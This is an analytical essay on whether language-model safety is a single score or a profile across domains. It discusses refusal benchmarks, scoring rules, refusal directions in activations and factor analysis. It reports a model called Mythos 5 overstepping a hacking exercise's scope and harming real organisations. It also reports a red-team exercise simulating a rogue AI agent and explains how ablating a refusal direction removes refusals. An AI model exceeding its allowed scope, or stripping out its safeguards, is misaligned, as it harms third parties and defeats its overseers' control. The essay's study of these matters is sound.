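# Whether the safety of a language model is a single quantity or a set of domain-specific features

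## Safety training, safety tests and a model's internal states

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language, but their developers train them to decline some, such as requests for help with a weapon or with stalking someone. People who test these models commonly report that one is safer than another. This treats safety as a scalar, a single number that ranks models. Researchers disagree about whether any single number can rank models by safety. They also disagree about whether a model's safe behaviour is located in an identifiable part of its network or spread throughout it.

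A single safety score can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave sixteen models the same 200 harmful requests and counted how often each one declined. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 61% of the requests overall, but 92% of those about violent crime and 17% of those about defamation. Of the fourteen kinds of harm in the test, only hate (65%) and intellectual property (56%) had rates close to the overall figure. The samples are small, with at most 13 requests about defamation, but a gap of 75 points is hard to attribute to chance.

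The ranking of two models can also change with the kind of request. Claude Opus 4.6 looks safer than Grok 4.20 overall, since it declined 88% of all the requests and Grok declined 78%, but Grok declined more of the requests about weapons of mass harm (86%, against 50% for Claude). The weapons comparison is less reliable because it rests on ten requests at most and leaves out those that a company's filter blocked before the model could answer. In what follows, a domain is a subject or kind of harm in which someone tests safety, and a model's safety profile is the list of its scores, one per domain. Safety is domain-conditional if a good score in one domain does not determine the score in another.

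### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run a vast amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, until it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) well. At this stage, the network will continue a recipe for poison about as readily as a recipe for soup. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model to report its tests, describes post-training towards the values in a written "constitution". Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between answers, assess safety and attack the model with hostile prompts. Developers in general use choices like these to train a model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset,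 also changes the weights and can either strengthen or weaken safe habits.

Developers train the model on examples rather than writing a list of forbidden subjects into the network, so how it handles a request unlike any of those examples depends on how the training generalises. Bugaud (2026) points out in *Unpredictable Safety* that much of this work assumes a model that refuses to help with bomb-making should also refuse to help with election manipulation or scientific fraud. The case for treating safety as a single quantity relies heavily on that assumption.

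A model can also fail to give a dangerous answer because it doesn't know one. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) contrast GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2, which cannot produce a weapon design. To separate willingness from ability, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards. The helpful-only Opus 5 fell well short of the skill needed to run a covert influence campaign on its own, while the finished model refused the tasks.

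Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, makes a model less useful, and a test of harmful prompts alone cannot detect it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal for two small models on OR-Bench, a set of test prompts built to expose over-refusal. Airavata-7B complied with 11.7% of harmful requests and Baichuan2-7B with 13.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the two would look equally safe if only harmful compliance were measured. But Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests, while Baichuan2 refused only 5.6%.

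One of the two rates can also improve while the other worsens within a single developer's line of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports tests of the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with legitimate and dual-use security work and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

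### From answers to an unsafe rate

To build a safety benchmark, researchers write or collect prompts, record a model's answers and pass them to a scorer, which consists of the judge, rubric and threshold used to turn an answer into a score. The judge is usually another language model. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, it reads the prompt and the answer, then labels the answer as either refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The unsafe rate is the share of prompts whose answers the judge finds unsafe, so 30 unsafe answers to 200 prompts make a rate of 15%.

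Some developers publish the rate of harmless responses instead of the failure rate. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The difference is only 1.49 percentage points, but it means the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

A scorer may grade answers on a scale when a plain label would lose too much detail. Bugaud's judge rated harmful guidance from 1 to 5, and he counted a score of 3 or more as compliance. By this measure, five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) complied with 69.7% of requests for help with scientific fraud. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces the figure to 21.7%, with the same answers and the same judge.

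The refusal rate depends on which cases are counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 110 of the 200 requests in its own words, which is 55% of all requests, or the 61% given above if only the 179 answers that the judge could classify are counted. Google's service blocked another 19 requests before the model wrote anything, and counting these as refusals too gives roughly 65% of all requests. The judge also adds some error. Li and colleagues found that it matched human coders on 95 of 100 sampled answers when deciding whether the model had complied.

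How a safety test should treat blocked requests depends on whether it is testing a model or the product around it. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones and gives refusal more weight. If it left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The first version omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context plays a large part. The index therefore gives a single score, but for a deliberately narrow part of safety.

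Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They object that these proportions ignore how severe a failure is and how often the situation that leads to it arises. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real traffic that such requests make up. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Weighted by real traffic, the rates are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, a roughly 800-fold difference. (Their table gives 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the table's own inputs.) The weighted rate still measures exposure to bad answers rather than the harm that results.

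An average can hide ordinary differences between domains. On HarmBench, a set of 300 harmful requests, one variant of the Qwen3.5 model tested in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) complied with 11.1% of requests overall, but with none of the chemical and biological requests and 24.6% of those for misinformation. A model with a low average can also be uneven. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested models with spoken requests and found that Muse Spark 1.2 had a substantially lower unsafe rate than its rivals but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm. When Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 in longer conversations, the newer model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Whether it is safer overall depends on how one weighs the domains, which cannot be determined from test results.

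### Activations, directions and features

All of this describes the model from the outside. Inside, the network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, read activations in Google's Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and at the last token before the answer, when the network has processed the whole request but not yet produced a word.

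To look for refusal in a model's activations, researchers averaged the activations for 32 prompts that call for a refusal, did the same for 32 harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space along which refusal may vary.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and two harmless ones give (1, −1) and (3, −3), with mean (2, −2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation x = (2, 1) lies 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along r. The harmful mean lies at 4.6 and the harmless mean at −0.4, so the new prompt is about midway between them.

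Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For unit vectors, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Between r and the direction (1, 0) it is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0, so a value of 0.5 or 0.6 means that the directions overlap substantially but also differ substantially.

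Researchers can also change an activation while the network is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x + αr. With α = 5, the example moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), far into the harmful region. Ablation removes the component along the direction, x − (x·r)r, and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. In the example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0 along r. The suitable value of α varies between networks because their activations differ in scale. For example, Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with α = 100 and a Llama model with α = 2.5.

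One direction may combine several things, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a list of many thousands of features, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that are active. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. To find refusal features, Joad and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts that the model had refused than on harmless prompts that it had answered. A feature active on 90% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered ones would score 0.85. They then either averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for steering, or set those ten features to zero and decoded the rest.

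### Why intervention is stronger evidence than correlation

Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary, subject and tone, as well as in whether the model refuses them. A direction computed as the difference between the two sets' mean activations reflects all of these, so it can separate the sets perfectly without playing any part in producing refusals.

Steering and ablation can show whether a direction in a model's internal states affects refusals or only tracks them. If refusals disappear when a researcher removes the direction and multiply when she adds it, while random directions of the same length do neither, then the direction affects refusals. The test has to include harmless prompts, since a change that makes the model refuse everything also raises its refusal rate on harmful ones. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified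 model had refused half of each. The unmodified model was therefore right on exactly half of the 200 prompts, which left room for its accuracy to rise or fall.

Interventions can mislead as well. A strong intervention may produce activations that no real prompt would produce. An ablation may have no effect only because another part of the network performs the same function. Joad and colleagues offer their interventions as a test of whether the directions are relevant to refusal, without claiming that refusal normally operates through them.

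### Two separate questions

The behavioural question is whether one number describes a model's safety. A researcher can investigate it from the model's answers, without examining the network's internals. The representational question is whether safety is localised, meaning that it depends on a small, identifiable part of the network or of its activation space. If safe behaviour is instead entangled with other abilities, nobody can change it without changing those abilities too. Four imagined models show why a single refusal direction, which some experiments appear to have found, doesn't imply that safety is a single quantity.

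| | Safety is localised | Safety is spread through the network |
|---|---|---|
| **One number describes behaviour** | Model A registers every kind of harm equally strongly along one direction. It refuses 90% of harmful requests in each domain, and ablating the direction ends refusal everywhere. | Model B also refuses 90% in each domain, but thousands of small contributions across all its layers produce the refusals. No small ablation stops them. |
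| **Behaviour needs a profile** | Model C has one refusal direction, which requests about weapons activate strongly and requests about defamation barely at all. It refuses 95% of the first and 15% of the second. | Model D learned a separate habit for each domain, each one mixed in with its general knowledge of the subject. Its refusal rates differ widely and no single part controls them. |

People tend to overlook Model C. Steering along its direction would make it refuse defamation requests too, so subjects share a mechanism for refusal but differ in how strongly they trigger it. Someone who saw only the steering experiment could easily mistake it for Model A, and someone who saw only the refusal rates could mistake it for Model D.

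The table also simplifies by treating the left-hand and right-hand columns as mutually exclusive. A network might have several small refusal mechanisms, one for each domain, and safety would then be localised in several places.

The two questions are logically independent, but the answer to one can still be evidence about the other. In Model C, an attacker who ablates the shared direction lowers both the weapons score, which starts at 95%, and the defamation score, which starts at 15%. Knowing the mechanism would let a tester predict that both scores would fall together, but not what they were before the attack.

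## When one number is enough to describe safety

A single number can record a model's whole safety profile and still be useless for ranking models. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests about fraud, 99% of those about hate and 40% of those about biological weapons, while model B refuses 80%, 80% and 78%. Writing each model's scores side by side gives 999,940 for A and 808,078 for B, and a reader can recover all three scores from each number. But A ranks higher only because fraud is first on the list. With biological weapons first, A would get 409,999 and B 788,080. A useful safety score has to preserve a ranking of models, and different people need different rankings.

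### Three claims behind a safety score

Someone who sums up a model's safety in one number, or objects to doing so, may have any of three claims in mind.

The trait claim is that one underlying property of a model causes all its safety scores. Write s(m, d) for the score of model m in domain d. Then each model has a quantity t(m) such that

s(m, d) = a(d) + b(d) × t(m) + e(m, d)

Here a(d) reflects how easy the domain is, b(d) is a positive number for how strongly the trait affects it, and e(m, d) is a leftover unrelated across domains. If the leftovers are small, models A and B cannot both exist, because A's better fraud score would require A to have a higher t than B, and its worse score on biological weapons would require a lower one. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for such a quantity in the correlations among scores, cannot by itself establish that t causes the scores,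 meaning that changing t would change them.

The index claim is the weaker claim that some formula for combining the scores helps people make a decision, whether or not a common trait exists. In the decathlon, officials use a points table to turn ten results into a total, and they can name a winner without believing that sprinting and javelin throwing depend on the same ability. An index should be judged by whether people make better decisions with it than without it.

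The profile claim is that safety is a function of the model, the domain and the situation (the language, the length of the conversation, the tools at hand), and that no index can replace that function. Taken strictly, this is true of almost anything with two or more parts, because any continuous formula that combines two independently varying scores into one number will give some different profiles the same number. The version worth debating is the empirical claim that real models' profiles differ so much that an index would hide differences that should change decisions. This version is compatible with the index claim as long as each index serves a limited purpose, but it conflicts with the trait claim when the differences that the trait leaves unexplained are small.

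### Four ways to combine the same scores

How models A and B compare depends heavily on the formula. In the last two rows of the table, 90% of harmful requests concern fraud, 9% hate and 1% biological weapons.

| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.793 | 0.793 | Neither |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.78 | B |
| Share of harmful requests on which the model fails | 1.6% | 20.0% | A |
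| Expected harm per request, if a biological failure is 1,000 times as bad as any other | 6.0 | 2.4 | B |

Anyone who uses the mean accepts that a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in any other. The mean also depends on how the tester divides safety into domains. Suppose a tester split fraud into phishing, investment scams and identity theft, and each model kept its fraud score on all three. A's mean would rise to 0.872 and B's only to 0.796, so the models would no longer be tied even though neither had changed.

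That kind of splitting does not affect the minimum. But the minimum ignores every domain except the worst, so a model with scores of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.40 would tie with A. Chance can also lower it. Suppose a model's true refusal rate for harmful requests is 90% in each of fourteen domains, and each domain is tested with ten prompts. The model's lowest observed score will average about 72%, because at least one domain is likely to score low by chance.

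Weighting by traffic changes the comparison considerably. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, A fails on about 16 (9 about fraud, 1 about hate and 6 about biological weapons), while B fails on 200 (180, 18 and 2). The ranking also depends on how severe each failure is. If q is a domain's share of requests, f the failure rate and v the severity of one failure, expected harm is the sum of q × f × v over the domains. If a biological failure has a severity of 1,000 and any other failure a severity of 1, expected harm for A is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60 × 1,000, or about 6.0, compared with about 2.2 for B. The two models break even when a biological failure is about 50 times as bad as an ordinary one. The ranking can also change with traffic. With the severity fixed at 1,000, A has the lower expected harm if fewer than about one harmful request in 2,000 concerns biological weapons.

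The severity figure therefore has to measure what it appears to measure, and in practice it rarely does. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. A grade of 4 on a five-point scale isn't necessarily twice as bad as a grade of 2, so multiplying by the grade can give a meaningless result.

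The sum also treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker can ask again. If attempts were independent, B would comply at least once in ten tries 92% of the time and A more than 99.9%, so B's large lead on a single request would shrink to 8 points. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording often refuses a close variant, so the refusal rate alone is not enough to predict how many attempts B would withstand.

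A veto rule sets a limit that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight, each scored in a band from 0 to 4. A system with an unsafe action rate of 20% or more gets band 0 for safety, regardless of its other safety results. If an evaluator applied the same limit to models A and B across all harmful requests together, B would fail, at 20.02%, and A would pass. If the evaluator applied it to each domain separately, both would fail. With a 25% limit on biological weapons alone, only A would fail. Whoever writes a veto rule therefore still has to choose domains and weights, though the choice is less visible than in an average.

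A veto also makes small differences near the limit matter a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, just over Raza and colleagues' limit. One fewer such run would have made it 19%, below the limit. With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. Raza and colleagues require a confidence interval with every score, but someone still has to decide what to do when the interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

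Their profile also has the problem of combining domains. Its safety dimension gives a single score for harmful outputs, misuse, resistance to attack, dangerous capabilities and privacy, although its designers built the framework to avoid single scores.

### Models that cannot be ranked

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. It is then safer under any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other. With many domains, dominance should be rare unless the scores rise and fall together. If each of fourteen domains were an independent coin toss between two models, one of them would win all fourteen once in 8,192 comparisons on average.

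People can agree on which model is safer without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone involved thinks a biological failure is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, B is safer on all their views. If their estimates run from 10 to 1,000, the break-even point of about 50 falls inside the range, so they can't rank the models without more evidence or a value judgement that some of them reject.

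Incomparability is different from a tie. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a way to tell them apart in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one must make it the better option. Suppose A's refusal rate on hate rose from 99% to 99.5%. Someone who had judged A and B equally safe would now have to call A safer. If they still wouldn't call either model safer, they regard the two as incomparable. A leaderboard can't show this, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal.

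Missing evidence can also prevent models from being compared. If a tester has never tested one of them on biological weapons, or has used a different scorer for it, no weighting will make their overall scores comparable. Raza and colleagues mark a dimension "not applicable" rather than zero when they have no suitable test for a type of system.

### The practical case for a scalar

People who want a single safety score have practical reasons. Developers have to decide whether to release a model, buyers and regulators have to compare models, and anyone who wants to know whether safety is improving needs something to track.

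A yes-or-no release decision can come from a checklist. A driving examiner checks eyesight, theory and road skills, and someone who can't brake fails even with excellent eyesight. Release also isn't always a simple yes or no. Anthropic adds safeguards against hacking to models it releases to the general public, such as Claude Fable 5, and switched them off for the exercise with Mythos 5. Such safeguards let a developer respond to weakness in one domain without withholding the whole model, but it could hardly plan that response from an average across domains.

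Buyers also need to compare models, but they don't all need the same comparison. A bank choosing a customer-service model will care far more about fraud than a biology laboratory will. Raza and colleagues therefore prescribe no default weights. They allow a weighted total for a specific decision if the evaluator declares and justifies the weights before scoring, which stops her from choosing weights that suit a favoured model. But many buyers lack the time or knowledge to set weights. Without a published index, they will probably rely on reputation, which also combines different risks into one judgment, but with unstated weights.

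The best technical argument for a single number is that it varies less by chance than domain scores, which makes changes over time easier to track. At a refusal rate of 80%, a test with 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, while one domain with 14 prompts has a standard error of about 11. A tester who watches 14 domains separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, has about an even chance of at least one false alarm. But a pooled score can also hide real changes. If an update turned model A into model B, the mean would stay at 0.793 while failures on fraud rose twentyfold and failures on biological weapons fell from 60% to 22%.

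These are good reasons to publish an index next to the profile. They don't support the trait claim, because a total is just as useful whatever causes its parts.

### From a scalar reward to a scalar trait

Another argument for the trait claim comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives each of a model's answers a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. If a single number shaped the model's behaviour, the model may have acquired a single quantity that corresponds to it.

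Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising one reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger needs perception, memory and movement. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that designers should often keep several objectives separate, partly because a single reward makes unsafe behaviour more likely. If a safety score adds objectives together, enough good answers about fraud will outweigh one disastrous answer about a pathogen, whatever finite weight the score gives to biological weapons.

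Neither side's position supports the conclusion that safety is a single trait. Even Silver and colleagues, who defend the scalar reward, expect it to produce many different abilities.

A small calculation shows how one reward can produce an uneven profile. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable parameter θ for each domain and refuses a harmful request in that domain with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It earns a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for failing, and the training requests follow the same 90, 9 and 1 per cent split as before. The expected reward is

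0.90 × p(fraud) + 0.09 × p(hate) + 0.01 × p(biological)

The slope of the overall refusal rate with respect to a domain's parameter is q × p × (1 − p), where q is the domain's share of requests and p is its refusal rate. If the model starts by refusing 50% of requests in every domain and trains in very small steps, the fraud parameter initially changes 90 times as fast as the biological weapons parameter. By the time the model refuses 99% of fraud requests, it refuses 88% of requests about hate and 57% of those about biological weapons. If the domains share one parameter instead, all three rates reach 99% together.

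The reward is the same whether a model uses shared weights across domains or separate weights for each, so it cannot show which kind of model the training has produced. Real networks share some weights across domains and not others, and researchers have to test how far training on fraud requests carries over to requests about pathogens. A scalar reward does provide an index, because a model's expected reward is one number. The mix of training requests determines how much each domain counts in that number, whether or not anybody chose the mix with severity in mind.

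### A model's disposition and a deployment's risk

So far, "safe" has described a model's disposition, which is how it would respond across a range of requests and situations, including some that may never arise. The word can also describe a deployment, which is a particular system with its users, tools and safeguards over some period. The risk of a deployment is the harm we should expect from it, and this depends only partly on the model's disposition.

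Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But ChatGPT had an estimated 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. After allowing for usage, severity and how poor the answers were, Yu and colleagues put the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's. The usage figures are rough assumptions, and nobody observed actual injuries. Still, the failure rate is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child, while the estimated total harm is more useful to a health agency deciding which company to call first.

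Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Likewise, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask about is ordinary synthetic biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

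The argument is that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation, which the model doesn't have, so training cannot make it sort such requests correctly. Stricter training will produce over-refusal, and laxer training will let misuse through. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners or account monitoring, where an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together.

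They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. The correction matters for a single score because it means that how much safety training can provide depends on the domain. A refusal rate measures something close to the safety people want when the requests are for child abuse images, but for phishing it mostly measures how suspicious the wording of the test prompts was.

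Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion as a blanket claim. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that deciding which belongs where takes care. Their reasoning also has a gap, because safety can depend on context while one model is still safer than another in each context. Whether a beam holds depends on the load, but engineers still measure the strength of steel, and one steel can be stronger than another under every load they try. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples do establish that no model can be proof against misuse, but this is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

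One of their premises is also weaker than it was in 2024, when they pointed out that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that trials of how much the company's models help people with biology had given concerning results, and that the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for biological weapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei was defending his company's record, but if he is right, refusals in this domain now prevent more harm than the essay allows.

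Their argument is weakest for models that act on their own. They partly acknowledge this, since they wrote mainly about misuse and expected the argument to apply less strongly to accidents. In the hacking exercise, the testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. No malicious user was hiding a purpose from it, so missing information about a user's intent can't explain why it affected real organisations. However, the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. The 21% rate is evidence about how the model tends to behave under those conditions, but a poor estimate of how often the public would meet such behaviour in a released product.

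### Low risk without a known disposition

A company can have good reason to think a deployment is low-risk while knowing little about the model's disposition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report considers separately whether the models have strong hidden capabilities, whether they are misaligned throughout or only in some contexts, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also treats internal use separately from use by customers.

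METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in alignment training and safeguards, thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

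Two models can have the same low risk for different reasons, and those reasons affect how the risk changes as the models become more capable. In a simplified calculation, risk is the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, times the chance that it is able to succeed, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If their safeguards are equally good, a model with a 50% chance of attempting and a 0.1% chance of being able to succeed has the same risk as one with a 0.5% chance of attempting and a 10% chance of being able to succeed. If both then become able to succeed half the time, the first model is 100 times as dangerous as the second, even though neither has become more likely to make the attempt. Ranking them by their original risk would not have revealed this difference in advance.

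METR's own assessments treat these factors separately. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without their developers' permission. An 80,000 Hours episode about this work, *Landmark new METR report*, divides the subject into motive, opportunity and means. For the assessment, a human tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude and looking for a way to start such an operation undetected. Because a person supplied the motive, the exercise could reveal weaknesses in the company's defences but gave no evidence about what Claude itself would do.

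Capability can also advance faster than a company's assessment of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It appeared in November and drew on much more private data than the October review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

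## Whether safe behaviours rise and fall together across models

If safety is a single trait, a model that refuses more fraud requests than other models should usually refuse more requests about hate and weapons too. Researchers have used two tools from psychology, factor analysis and item response theory, to look for this pattern in the scores of many models. Psychologists have argued since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 about what the same pattern means in human intelligence tests.

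### Correlations, loadings and factors

The correlation between two tests across a set of models is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The invented table below covers four tests. Models score higher on the first three by refusing harmful requests, and on the last by answering harmless ones.

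| | Fraud | Hate | Weapons | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.54 |
| **Hate** | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.48 |
| **Weapons** | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | −0.42 |
| **Harmless requests** | −0.54 | −0.48 | −0.42 | 1 |

In factor analysis, a researcher looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce these correlations. One factor is enough here. Suppose its correlations with the four tests, called loadings, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6. If the tests have nothing else in common, any two of them correlate at the product of their loadings, so fraud and hate should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as they do. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores across models) that the factor explains. This share is 81% for fraud, 36% for harmless requests and 57.5% on average across the four tests.

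One factor often isn't enough to explain the correlations. If hate and weapons correlated at 0.1 instead of 0.56, with the other figures unchanged, fraud's loading would have to be above 2. A loading here is a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so the researcher would have to add a second factor.

Principal component analysis is a similar method. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum, and so on. Each sum, called a component, has an eigenvalue, which is its variance in units of one test's variance. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 2.69 out of 4, or 67% of the variance. This is higher than the factor's 57.5% because a component also includes some variation specific to single tests, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable. Researchers often decide how many factors or components to keep using parallel analysis,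 which keeps only those with larger eigenvalues than random data of the same size would give.

### Item response theory

A refusal rate gives every prompt the same weight, although some prompts fool almost every model and others fool none. Item response theory estimates the properties of the prompts and the models together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

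P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, its tendency to give the kind of answer the test rewards. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model answers safely half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the probability of a safe answer changes around that point. On a prompt with b = 1 and a = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 answer safely 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the prompt distinguishes poorly between the models.

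Ability estimates can separate models whose plain scores are bunched near the top. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of 1,000 prompts on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. The estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. However, the top of that range depends on very few failures, since a score of 99.9% means one unsafe answer.

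The formula assumes one ability for the whole test, so a good fit on one benchmark is weak evidence that safety as a whole is a single quantity. Spagliardi and colleagues fit a separate ability for each benchmark and argue that safety benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying competence. To test for a general factor, researchers can compare statistical models with one θ to those with several, or estimate an ability for each benchmark and run a factor analysis on the estimates.

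### What a general factor would show

A general factor would mean that a model's scores on some safe behaviours predict its scores on others. If a model ranked near the top on nine behaviours, a tester could expect it to rank well on a tenth, and could perhaps drop some tests.

Even if there is a general factor, a model may be safer in some domains than in others, because correlations don't depend on average scores. If three models refuse 90%, 80% and 70% of fraud requests but 50%, 40% and 30% of weapons requests, the two scores correlate perfectly, yet every model's refusal rate is 40 percentage points lower for weapons. The factor could also be something other than safety, such as strictness, general capability or the amount that developers spend on training. In the invented table, a higher value of the factor makes a model better on three tests and worse on the fourth.

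### The evidence for one factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Many scenarios give the model a reason not to behave well. In one, a user cites his experience at a startup accelerator to pressure the model to withdraw a sound criticism of his business. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

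The average correlation between pairs of behaviours was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Loadings on the first component were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours, ranging from 0.23 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to 0.96 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden compare this component to *g*, the general factor in human intelligence.

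Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.113. This corresponds to about 1.3% of the variance, which is too little to show that models with generally good conduct handle self-preservation either better or worse. With 24 models, two unrelated scores will often correlate that strongly by chance. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that models with generally good conduct preserve themselves less. But a high grade on their scale means good conduct, so the negative sign would mean that these models handle self-preservation slightly worse.

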